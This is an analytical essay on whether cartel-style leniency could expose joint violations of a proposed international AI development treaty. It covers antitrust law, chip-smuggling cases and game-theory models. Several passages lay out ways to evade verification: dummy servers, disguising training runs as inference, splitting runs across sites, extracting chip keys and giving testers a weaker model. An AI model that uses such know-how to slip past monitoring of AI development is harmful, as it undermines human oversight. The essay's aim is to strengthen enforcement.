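# Cartel leniency as a model for exposing joint violations of an AI agreement

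## Cartel leniency and agreements on AI: the background

A cartel is a group of firms that should compete but secretly agree not to. Its members fix prices, decide who will win a tender, or divide up customers and territories. In the United States this is a crime for which executives go to prison. Leniency is a rule that spares or reduces punishment for a member who reports the cartel and cooperates with the authorities. In its strictest form, first-reporter immunity, the first member to report escapes punishment and the rest get no relief.

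The leniency rule could also be useful outside competition law, where other secrets depend on several parties keeping them. It might be used in an AI agreement, a proposed international agreement that limits or monitors AI development or the chips used for it. Firms that broke such an agreement together would depend on each other's silence, much as cartel members do.

### Why cartels are hard to see, and what leniency offers

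Buyers who pay a cartel's price usually don't know it, because the invoice looks like any other. Outside economists do only somewhat better. Prices that rise together may reflect a secret meeting or a rise in the cost of oil, and four bids for a road contract look much the same whether or not three of the bidders agreed beforehand to lose. Evidence of the agreement itself, such as meetings, messages and tables of who sold what to whom, would settle the matter, but the cartel's members hold nearly all of it. An authority can raid offices to find this evidence, but it needs a reason to choose those offices.

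Leniency programs obtain evidence against a cartel by offering one of its members protection from prosecution. *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, sets out the current US terms. If a firm confesses before the Department's Antitrust Division has opened an investigation or heard of the cartel from anybody else, and it meets the other conditions, the Division will not charge the firm or any of its current directors, officers and employees who also cooperate. A firm that comes later can still qualify if no one else has done so and the Division lacks the evidence to convict it, but prosecutors then decide whether to protect its staff. Individuals can also apply for themselves before an investigation begins. An applicant that is still gathering evidence can ask for a marker, which confirms its place as first in line and prevents anyone else from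 getting a marker for the same conspiracy while it is held.

In exchange, the firm has to confess fully, cooperate until the investigation ends and do its best to repay the people it overcharged. Its customers can still sue. Leniency removes the criminal charge, so the value of the offer depends on how much the firm fears that charge, and an authority that could impose only a small fine would have little to offer. The same chapter describes prison and other criminal sanctions for individuals as "the single most effective deterrent to antitrust offenses", and the Division typically asks for prison when it wins a conviction.

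The Antitrust Division began offering leniency in 1978, at first leaving the decision largely to its prosecutors. In August 1993 it rewrote the policy so that a firm that met the conditions before an investigation began could count on leniency. It added a policy for individuals in 1994, and its April 2022 amendments included a requirement that a firm report promptly once it discovers the offence. The European Commission, which can fine firms but cannot imprison anyone, published its first leniency notice in 1996 and replaced it in 2002 and again in 2006. These programmes are narrow. According to the Justice Department's *Leniency Policy* page, the US corporate policy covers only price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation, and is distinct from the self-disclosure policies that other parts of the Department later adopted for other crimes.

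### What an AI agreement might forbid, and how anyone would check

No binding international agreement limited AI development as of early December 2026, so only proposals can show what one would forbid. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival, and their draft is accordingly strict. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they describe many of their numbers as guesses.

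The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Governments would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Governments would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

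Other rules cover hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost around $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would announce each transfer of AI chips two weeks ahead. The agreement would also ban some research, including work on training methods that could evade the limits by spreading a run over many small sites. A violator might therefore hide a cluster, carry out a forbidden training run or forbidden research, or make a false declaration about a known facility.

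Monitors would track each new AI chip from the factory through sale and transfer until it was installed in a declared facility. Inside those facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared workloads to check that the declarations were true. Outside them, governments would rely on satellites, sales records, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services. If governments had credible information about a suspected site, they could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

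How well detection works depends heavily on the size of what somebody is hiding. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP, and rate each detection method for use by foreign governments.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellite and aerial surveillance | Whistleblower programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
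| 100,000 | about 3 hours | very useful | very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | somewhat useful | very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | no rating | very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | no rating | very useful |

In the third row, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a prohibited run in under twelve days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily anyone could find it. Their ratings are judgements, and they report no test of them, but the pattern is plausible. Heat, floor space and power lines shrink roughly in proportion to the cluster. The number of people who know about it probably shrinks much more slowly, since even a small secret site needs people to sell, install and run the chips.

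The draft also has a political gap, because a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of itself. Each would still spy on the other, but testimony from insiders would be especially valuable if one of the two governments refused to let inspectors in.

### Where the talks stand

Actual diplomacy is far from this. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead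 of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the channel was still not operating in mid-November and that the two governments communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this into a written statement. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting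 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further detail on what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. Trump had also said on the Shenzhen trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so it is unclear what he meant by "guardrails".

Rivalry over chips has continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The same week, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partner countries, not including China, had signed a declaration in which they promised, among other things, to act together against the smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

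The next occasion is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The main themes include new technologies but also simpler economic regulation, the Romanian outlet Realitatea reported in *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who judged before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Little has happened since to contradict him. An incident channel sets no limit on AI development, so nobody would have a violation of a limit to confess under a leniency scheme. Leniency would become relevant only if the talks produced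 obligations that firms or governments could break.

### Whistleblowers and participants who confess

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and others who report a violation in good faith. Governments would have to prevent retaliation against them, treat any gagging clause in their contracts as void, and offer them and their families asylum. The draft leaves open whether informants would be paid. Scher and colleagues think that payment would strengthen the incentive to report but might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

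A whistleblower in this sense may be innocent. Suppose a technician at a data centre notices racks of chips that are missing from the official register. She fears for her job and perhaps for her safety, so she needs protection from her employer or her government. The firm that installed the racks broke the rules, and a ban on retaliation does not help it if prosecutors can charge it based on its own confession. A leniency applicant is a party like this firm, which took part in the violation and asks the authorities to let it off.

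The technician loses nothing if a colleague reports first, and may well be relieved. But a firm that reports second loses its immunity, and leniency works largely through the fear of that loss. The firm can also provide much more evidence than the technician, who has seen some racks. It has the contracts, the shipping papers and the names of everyone it dealt with.

A whistleblower can also be an offender, as when an engineer helps to run a prohibited training job and then reports it. Scher and colleagues clearly have such people in mind, since they hope that participants in a secret project will come to fear it and speak up. But none of the fifteen articles in their draft pardons a participant's own violation. The closest wording is in the ban on retaliation, which covers "civil or criminal actions". On its natural reading, the ban stops a government from prosecuting the engineer because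 she reported. It is much less clear whether it also stops a prosecutor from charging her over the training run. A guilty firm would struggle to use the clause because it protects "individuals", although its examples include suppliers.

Other provisions resemble leniency but fall short of it. Governments could pay owners to bring their chips into monitored facilities, which rewards compliance rather than confession. A government that discovers a training run above the limits on its territory must halt and report it, but the draft offers nothing in return. If other countries have resorted to sabotage or military force against a violator, they must stop once it verifiably gives up the chips. No clause gives a guilty party a reason to report before its partners do. Other proposals may differ, and one draft is not evidence that nobody has thought of the idea. But this long draft was written by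 people who expect cheating and rely on insiders to reveal it, and it still omits leniency, which competition authorities use for that purpose.

The omission may be an oversight, or there may be good reasons for it. Cartel members are firms whose governments want to catch them, but a government might itself be running a hidden AI project. An exposed cartel loses the ability to overcharge, whereas an exposed AI developer might lose the most valuable thing it owns, even with immunity from prosecution. The question is therefore whether first-reporter immunity, offered to firms or to their executives, could destabilize joint efforts to conceal violations of an AI agreement.

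## Which violations of an AI agreement need several parties

First-reporter immunity can make parties race to report only if at least two of them can each expose the others. A firm that breaks an agreement alone has no reason to hurry, because nobody else can report first. A firm whose accomplices know too little to expose it has little reason to hurry either. Whether immunity could help enforce an AI agreement therefore depends partly on how many parties each kind of violation needs.

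Leniency depends on how many participants know about the violation and can decide for themselves whether to confess. Counting every company involved would overstate that number. Some may be suppliers whom the violator deceived. A deceived supplier can tip off the authorities once it becomes suspicious, but it gains nothing from immunity because it is innocent. Other companies may belong to the same owner. A developer and its data-centre subsidiary can have separate names and bank accounts, but the same board decides whether either of them confesses, so they won't race each other to do it.

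### Who took part in the chip-smuggling cases

No AI agreement is in force, so the closest evidence comes from US export controls, which require a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted five federal prosecutions with 14 defendants by 1 December. These cases differ from a treaty violation because China does not forbid the trade, but moving chips out of an agreement's tracking system would take many of the same steps.

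The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations against Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, the general manager of the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

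Super Micro's compliance staff had to approve the sales, so the conspirators allegedly deceived them too. They gave the staff false documents that named Company-1 as the final user, and they filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers at an inspection, according to EconoTimes. When the US Commerce Department planned its own inspection in December, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

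If the allegations are true, the knowing participants included two Super Micro managers, several brokers and the executives of Company-1. It is less clear what the customers knew. The Standard's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* relays a claim that Company-1 was OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and that Alibaba was among the final buyers. Alibaba denies business ties with the firms involved and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia.

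Super Micro is hard to classify. Prosecutors have not charged the company either, and it maintains that senior management knew nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. But Liaw sat on its board, and The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the front company accounted for 5% of what Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, which would have given Super Micro a reason not to look too closely. A company can evidently contain both conspirators and the people they are deceiving, so it matters whether executives can report separately from their firm.

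Any of the main participants could have exposed the rest. They had used encrypted messaging apps to discuss quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to fool the inspectors, and each presumably had a copy of the messages. The Justice Department credited an FBI investigation in its announcement but didn't explain what started it, so an early informant is possible. The only public cooperation is Sun's. He pleaded guilty to four counts in the autumn of 2026, months after his arrest, and his plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large.

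More is public about how some of the other schemes came to light:

- **Suspicious suppliers.** Three would-be buyers tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off law enforcement. The sale fell through.
- **Inspections and undercover work.** Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a shell company near Houston, pleaded guilty to smuggling after he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Commerce Department agents had stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. That May, in a separate scheme, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Agents seized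 more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.
- **A partner's email.** Greg Lui, who owned a computer company in California, allegedly told manufacturers that his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an email in which one of his alleged partners told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers in one order had gone to China. Prosecutors now cite it.

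No guilty participant in these accounts came forward before the authorities knew of the scheme. The participants may have stayed silent because going first earned no reliable reward, or because they had customers and relatives in places where American immunity would not protect them. The cases don't show which reason mattered more, and the five prosecutions include only schemes that failed.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, prosecutors allege that two men in New York and Virginia each conspired independently with employees of the same Hong Kong logistics company. If so, those employees could have exposed both schemes with one confession in return for leniency, a risk for any smugglers who use the same specialist.

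### The chip-diversion case

The chip-diversion case adapts such a scheme to an AI agreement that tracks every chip from the factory to a declared facility. Suppose a chip supplier sells 1,000 H100s to an assembler, which builds them into servers. A broker buys the servers through a shell company and registers them at a declared data centre. Dummies fill the racks there, while the real servers go to a data-centre operator with an unregistered hall in another country. A forbidden training run in that hall would take under twelve days.

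In the fullest version of the scheme, all four parties know that the registration is false. The supplier has the sales records and the chips' serial numbers. The assembler can match those numbers to particular servers. The broker has dealt with everyone and holds the payment records, the false registration and the order for the dummies. The operator knows where the chips are and what they are computing.

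Some of these confessions would be more useful than others. An authority enforcing an AI agreement would want above all to find the chips. The broker or the operator could probably give investigators the address on the first day, but the supplier may have no idea where the chips went. Its confession would lead investigators to the assembler or the broker, and they would have to trace the chips from there.

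The scheme could also work with fewer knowing participants. If the supplier believes the paperwork, only three participants know about the violation. If the assembler also believes false papers, as Lui's manufacturers allegedly did, only the broker and the operator know. And if the operator owns the shell company and employs the broker, one party controls the whole violation.

Stricter checks by suppliers would raise the number again. A supplier that visits the site and tests the machines is harder to fool, so a smuggler has to give up, risk a tip-off, or recruit an insider at the supplier, who would then also have something to confess.

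### Clusters, training runs, research and tests

The owner of an undeclared cluster may not need an accomplice. It could fail to register chips that it bought before the agreement took effect, and keep them in its own building. A cluster of 100 H100s, well over the draft treaty's limit of 16 for an undeclared site, would have cost only about $3 million in 2025, which many companies could afford. An owner who still has to buy chips needs a seller, and may need a landlord and an electricity supplier. The seller would probably know that something was wrong, but the landlord and the electricity supplier might notice only that the bills were large.

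*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done and verifiers check it. The data centre has to show that too few chip-hours are unexplained for a prohibited training run. To hide such a run on declared hardware, a violator therefore has to disguise the chip-hours it used as permitted work.

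In the shared-training case, a developer rents 5,000 registered H100s from a cloud provider, which leases space in a data-centre host's building. The developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At the training speeds they estimate, the run takes a little over three weeks and uses about 2.8 million chip-hours. The registry lists the chips as answering users' questions with an existing model.

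The developer knows everything and holds the code, the training data and the finished model. The cloud provider has the job records, the bills and measurements of traffic between the chips. The developer could deceive the provider by mislabeling the work, but a provider that rewrites the registry itself knows about the deception. The host has the least evidence. It can see how much power the chips draw, but Scher and Thiergart think that such measurements alone would rarely distinguish training from other work when someone is trying to disguise the training. The host becomes a knowing participant if the others ask it to alter the meter readings or keep inspectors out of a room. Even then, it might know only that its customers were hiding something, so its confession would give the authorities a reason to inspect the chips but wouldn't prove that the run took place.

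Monitoring equipment can add parties to this case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes sensors that record power use and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. If an outside firm maintains them, the violator has to fool or recruit that firm too. Baker and colleagues are cautious about how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on the "number and loyalty of accomplices". Leniency depends on the same two things, and an agreement can change how many accomplices a violator needs.

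A violator could also spread the run over several small sites. Scher and Thiergart see this as a serious problem for verification, since data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. If the sites had separate owners, a leniency programme would have more organisations that might confess, but each would see only part of the run and might honestly mistake it for something else.

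Prohibited research on algorithms needs even less help than building a small cluster does. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that developers came up with around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, and the draft agreement would let people keep twice as many chips as that without monitoring. One team, or even one person, could do this research. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team may have to rent chips to test its idea at scale. The provider would then have usage records, though it might not understand them.

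The number of parties to a false test result depends largely on the rules. A developer that tests its own model can lie alone. If the agreement requires an outside tester, the developer can bribe the tester, which creates two parties with proof against each other. But the developer could also hand over a weaker model than the one it uses, and the tester would sign the report in good faith. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat ensuring that evaluators have the right model as a separate problem. Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions of a company should sign its declarations of compliance. That would add people who could report a violation, but they would all belong to the same organisation.

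Finally, a violator could disable the security features of its chips. In one proposal, each chip would hold a secret digital key and use it to report its location. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. A well-equipped laboratory with physical access to a chip might extract the key without help. A less capable violator would need a specialist or an insider at the chip maker, and that person could expose every customer who had bought the service.

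The table sets out these judgements. Only the first row has actual cases behind it.

| Violation | Organisations that must take part | What each would know and could prove | Could one organisation or state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting chips from a factory or distributor | An intermediary and the site that receives the chips; the maker, assembler and shipper may be deceived | Intermediary: false papers, payments, the route. Receiving site: the chips and their location. Maker and assembler: sales records and serial numbers | A firm could if it owns both the intermediary and the site. A state could if it controls a chip factory |
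| Running an undeclared cluster | The owner; a chip seller or landlord if it lacks chips or space | Owner: everything. Seller: invoices and delivery records. Landlord: lease and power use, often without the purpose | Yes, with chips it already has and its own building |
| Hiding a training run on declared hardware | The developer and whoever operates the hardware | Developer: code, data and the model. Operator: job records, network traffic and the true registry | Yes, if the developer runs its own data centre |
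| Prohibited algorithm research | The research team; a chip provider for large experiments | Team: code, notes and results. Provider: bills and usage records, rarely the purpose | Yes, and sometimes one person could |
| False test results or declarations | The developer; an outside tester if the rules require one and it colludes | Developer: the real results and the real model. Tester: raw results and requests to change them | Yes, if it tests itself or deceives the tester |
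| Disabling chip security features | Whoever holds the chips; a specialist or insider if it lacks the skill | Holder: the altered chips. Specialist: the method and the list of customers | Yes, with a capable laboratory; easier for a state |

A single organisation could carry out any of the violations in the table under some conditions, which often depend on the violation's size. Few organisations could secretly assemble 10,000 chips without partners, but satellites would have a good chance of spotting such a site. Assembling a hundred chips might not require a partner. Leniency would probably add most to detection between these sizes. A cluster of about 1,000 chips is hard to find by satellite, but it costs about $31 million at the same 2025 price, and most violators would have to buy the hardware through someone else.

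### Several organisations under one government

In the state-programme case, a government's security ministry orders a developer to train a prohibited model in secret. The ministry knows why it wants the model and what the government has told its treaty partners. The developer holds the code, the model and perhaps a written order. A state-owned data-centre operator may also know about the training run. In principle, this closely resembles the shared-training case, because each party could prove what the others had done.

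But these parties are less independent of each other than a commercial developer and its cloud provider are. The government controls the operator and can punish the developer for talking. The government has no use for immunity from its own prosecutors, and the developer could only confess safely to somebody abroad. So although two or three organisations share the secret, the government alone may decide whether to confess. A firm that acts under state orders also raises separate legal problems.

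Verification specialists worry most about states, which is a problem for the leniency model. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be involved in future major AI projects, and they treat well-resourced states as the main threat to an agreement. Scher's list of likely violators includes secret government projects, established companies that mostly obey the law, and rogue academics. Leniency seems best suited to the companies, because academics may have no partners and government projects may have no partner free to speak.

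A state programme can still depend on outsiders. Only a handful of companies make cutting-edge chips, and a government without a suitable factory would have to get them from abroad. It might use the same kinds of brokers, shell companies and freight firms seen in the American prosecutions. Some of these would operate under other governments, which could prosecute them or offer them immunity. A broker in Bangkok could reveal how many chips went to a secret programme without knowing anything about the model. The state programme would then also involve chip diversion, and leniency might expose its chip supply even if nobody in the ministry came forward.

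### Cheaper training and more integrated firms

Violations will probably need fewer parties over time. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If the computation needed for some dangerous ability fell from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, a violator that wanted to finish in about four months would need 100 H100s instead of 1,000. It could then do without the landlord, and perhaps the broker.

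The ban on algorithm research would slow this down. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would drop to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative. He also expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. Fewer human researchers would then share a secret, and immunity would not benefit the AI systems, since they can't be prosecuted.

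Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, has a similar effect without any technical progress. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its own models and runs them in its own data centres. In the shared-training case, such a company would replace the developer, the cloud provider and the host. Outside factories would still make its chips, but they would deliver them legally and not learn of a prohibited run months later. Negotiators could counter this by requiring an independent firm to keep the registry or maintain the sensors. Without such a rule, the only insiders who could expose the company would be its own staff.

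## How immunity for the first confessor breaks a conspiracy

Confession ends a profitable arrangement and invites lawsuits from customers, so a firm will expose its partners only if silence looks worse. Scott Hammond (2004), who then directed criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, set out three conditions for this in *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program*. Cartel members must face severe punishment if they don't report, believe that the authority may well catch them anyway, and be able to predict how it will treat them if they confess. The Division still works from this list, which Kumar (2023) repeated in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Manish Kumar Delivers Remarks at Global Competition Review* after the 2022 revision of the leniency policy.

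### Punishment, detection and predictable rules

Hammond thought that fines alone could be severe enough, provided that firms couldn't treat them as a business expense. In the United States, latecomers often paid 30% or more of what they had earned from the price-fixed product during the conspiracy, and he considered European fines heavier still. But he thought prison was a stronger deterrent than any fine. His investigators had found cartels that fixed prices in Europe and Asia but left American customers alone, sometimes even though the United States was the largest market, because the executives feared going to jail there. Cartel members have an obvious motive to tell American prosecutors that they left American customers alone, but Hammond says that investigators verified it.

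The second company to confess can fare much worse than the first. *A Matter of Trust*, a speech by Powers, a later official of the Division, describes two sellers of packaged seafood that did not get leniency. StarKist had to pay $100 million, the legal maximum, and Bumble Bee's fine was only $25 million because it could not afford more. Prosecutors also charged four executives. Leniency would have spared either company the fine and its executives the charges. Powers adds that some firms have missed leniency by hours.

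Fear of detection matters because a firm that expects never to be caught has no reason to seek immunity. Hammond illustrates how this fear spreads with an emergency meeting of five cartel members, one of whom hasn't shown up or returned anyone's calls. He may have missed his plane, or he may be in a prosecutor's office. The other four can't tell which, and each knows the others are wondering too. Their doubts about one another might be enough to make any of them confess.

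The Division learned from experience that leniency has to be predictable. Under the discretionary programme of 1978, about one firm a year applied, and the Division uncovered no international cartels through it. Hammond reports that applications rose nearly twentyfold after the 1993 revision made leniency automatic for early applicants. He says this required giving up prosecutorial discretion, which meant granting immunity to some firms that his colleagues would have preferred to prosecute. But the revision also opened leniency to firms already under investigation and extended automatic protection to their cooperating employees, so the rise in applications doesn't show how much certainty contributed by itself.

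### A cartel whose members are tempted to cheat

Two simplified models show how the three conditions work together. Both leave out a great deal, and their numbers are invented for illustration.

In the repeated game, a cartel has to survive from year to year. When everyone else charges a high price, a firm that secretly charges slightly less can take its partners' customers. It holds back only because they would find out and the cartel would collapse. Suppose each member gains c in every year that the cartel works, while a member that cheats gains a larger amount, d, once, after which nobody gains anything. Each year the authority detects the cartel with probability p. If it does, every member pays a fine F and the cartel then starts up again. Members value later gains less, so a gain next year is worth δ times the same gain today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is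 close to 1 for patient firms.

A loyal member expects to make c − pF each year. Over all future years, with each one discounted, this adds up to (c − pF)/(1 − δ). A cheat makes d this year but still risks the fine, because it took part in the agreement. Without leniency, members therefore stay loyal if

(c − pF)/(1 − δ) ≥ d − pF.

Now suppose that a cheat can report the cartel at the same moment and escape the fine. Cheating is then worth the full d, and loyalty requires

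(c − pF)/(1 − δ) ≥ d.

With c = 10, d = 17, p = 0.1 and F = 20, a loyal member expects 8 a year. Without leniency, cheating is worth 15, so the cartel holds if δ is at least 0.47. With leniency, cheating is worth 17 and the minimum δ rises to 0.53. If members have a δ of 0.5, loyalty is worth 16 to each of them. That is more than cheating is worth without leniency but less than it is worth with leniency, so leniency breaks the cartel.

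The effect depends heavily on the risk of detection, as the table shows for the same values of c, d and F.

| Yearly chance of detection (p) | Minimum δ without leniency | Minimum δ if a cheat can report and escape the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

In the top row leniency changes nothing, because a cheat that runs no risk of a fine gains nothing by escaping it. Leniency multiplies the effect of ordinary detection but cannot replace it. *On the Design of Leniency Programs* (Chen and Rey, 2012) uses the same two inequalities, with d set at twice c, and also finds that an authority that only cancels fines achieves nothing if there is no chance of detection. The authority would have to pay informants instead.

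Very patient cartel members, with a δ of 0.9, stay loyal in every row of this example, with or without leniency. Emons (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, finds something similar in a richer model, where firms that collude more earn more but are more likely to be detected. If the firms are patient enough, leniency is ineffective and may even increase collusion.

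Nobody ever confesses in the repeated game. If δ is too low, the firms foresee that someone will cheat and never form the cartel, and if δ is high enough, they form it and keep quiet. Leniency deters some cartels from starting, but the model doesn't explain why a firm would join one, stay loyal for years and then go to the authorities. A firm would do that only if something changed after the conspiracy began.

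### Two parties deciding whether to report

The reporting game starts later, when two parties have already broken the law together and each can prove what the other did. Four quantities matter:

- **F** is the removable sanction, the punishment that immunity can take away.
- **L** is the remaining loss, which a party suffers on exposure even with immunity.
- **R** is retaliation, the harm that falls only on a party that confesses.
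- **q** is the detection risk, the chance that the violation comes to light if both stay silent.

In the United States, customers can normally sue a cartel member for three times their loss, but Powers notes that a successful leniency applicant can limit this to the loss itself. The applicant still owes that amount, so it belongs in L, while the other two-thirds of the damages belong in F because cooperation removes them.

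If both parties stay silent, each expects to lose q(F + L). A party that reports alone avoids F but loses L + R. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to lose F/2 + L + R. A party that stays silent while its partner reports loses F + L for certain. The table gives each party's expected loss, with numbers for F = 100, L = 30, R = 0 and q = 0.1.

| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
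|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | q(F + L) = 13 | F + L = 130 |
| **Report** | L + R = 30 | F/2 + L + R = 80 |

Joint silence is stable if neither party would do better by reporting alone, which means that q(F + L) ≤ L + R. Rearranged, this is

q ≤ (L + R)/(F + L).

With F = 100, L = 30 and no retaliation, the threshold is 30/130, or 0.23. The parties keep quiet if the chance of detection is below 23%, and each wants to report if it is higher. Retaliation of 50 raises the threshold to 0.62. At R = 100 the threshold reaches 1, so no risk of detection is high enough to make a party want to report. This happens whenever R is as large as F, because confessing then hurts the confessor as much as the punishment would have. A large L also raises the threshold, which is 0.75 when L is 300 and there is no retaliation.

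Doubt about the immunity itself also raises the threshold. If an applicant thinks there is a 20% chance that prosecutors will refuse or revoke its immunity, reporting alone costs it another 20 on average, and the threshold rises from 0.23 to 0.38. An authority that gives its officials discretion over immunity might therefore have to detect far more violations to get the same number of confessions.

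The right-hand column of the table is where the empty chair comes in. A party that expects its partner to report will want to report too if F/2 + L + R is less than F + L. L cancels out, which leaves

R < F/2.

L drops out because the partner's report will cause that loss anyway. With F = 100, the parties will rush to confess only if R, the retaliation, is below 50. If R is between 50 and 100, a party that expects its partner to report does better to stay silent and take the punishment. It might still report if it expected its partner to stay silent and detection were likely enough, but it would no longer report out of fear that its partner would.

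The same calculation for more parties gives a stricter condition. If all n members rush to confess and only one gets immunity, each has a one-in-n chance of it, so joining the rush is worthwhile only if R is below F/n. With four members and F = 100, retaliation must be below 25. A larger group has more members who might start a rush, but each gains less from confessing once everyone else is doing so.

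In the numerical example, each party prefers silence if it trusts the other to stay silent and confession if it doesn't, so silence and a rush to confess are both self-fulfilling. With q = 0.1 and no retaliation, confessing becomes the better choice once a party thinks its partner is more than about 25% likely to confess. Retaliation of only 20 would raise this threshold to about 55%. Without leniency, no amount of suspicion would make confessing better than silence, because a confessor would incur F too.

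Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* (2004) treats this loss of trust as central to how leniency works. He argues that programmes which only cancel fines can deter cartels in three ways. They protect a defector from fines, protect it from punishment by its partners, and make it riskier to take part in a cartel at all. The 2003 version of the paper describes this risk using an idea from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who studied how people choose between two stable outcomes when they are unsure what others will do. A cartel that is profitable while everyone stays loyal may still be too risky to join, because one member's doubts could ruin the rest.

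### Why investigations produce confessions

An investigation can supply the change that the repeated game lacks. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, split detection into two steps. The authority opens a review of an industry with some probability, and if nobody confesses, it proves its case with a further probability. Suppose that it reviews one industry in ten and proves half of its cases. The risk to a silent cartel is 5% before a review and 50% once the review opens. In the reporting game with no retaliation, this raises the risk from well below the threshold of 0.23 to well above it, but with retaliation of 50 the parties would still keep quiet.

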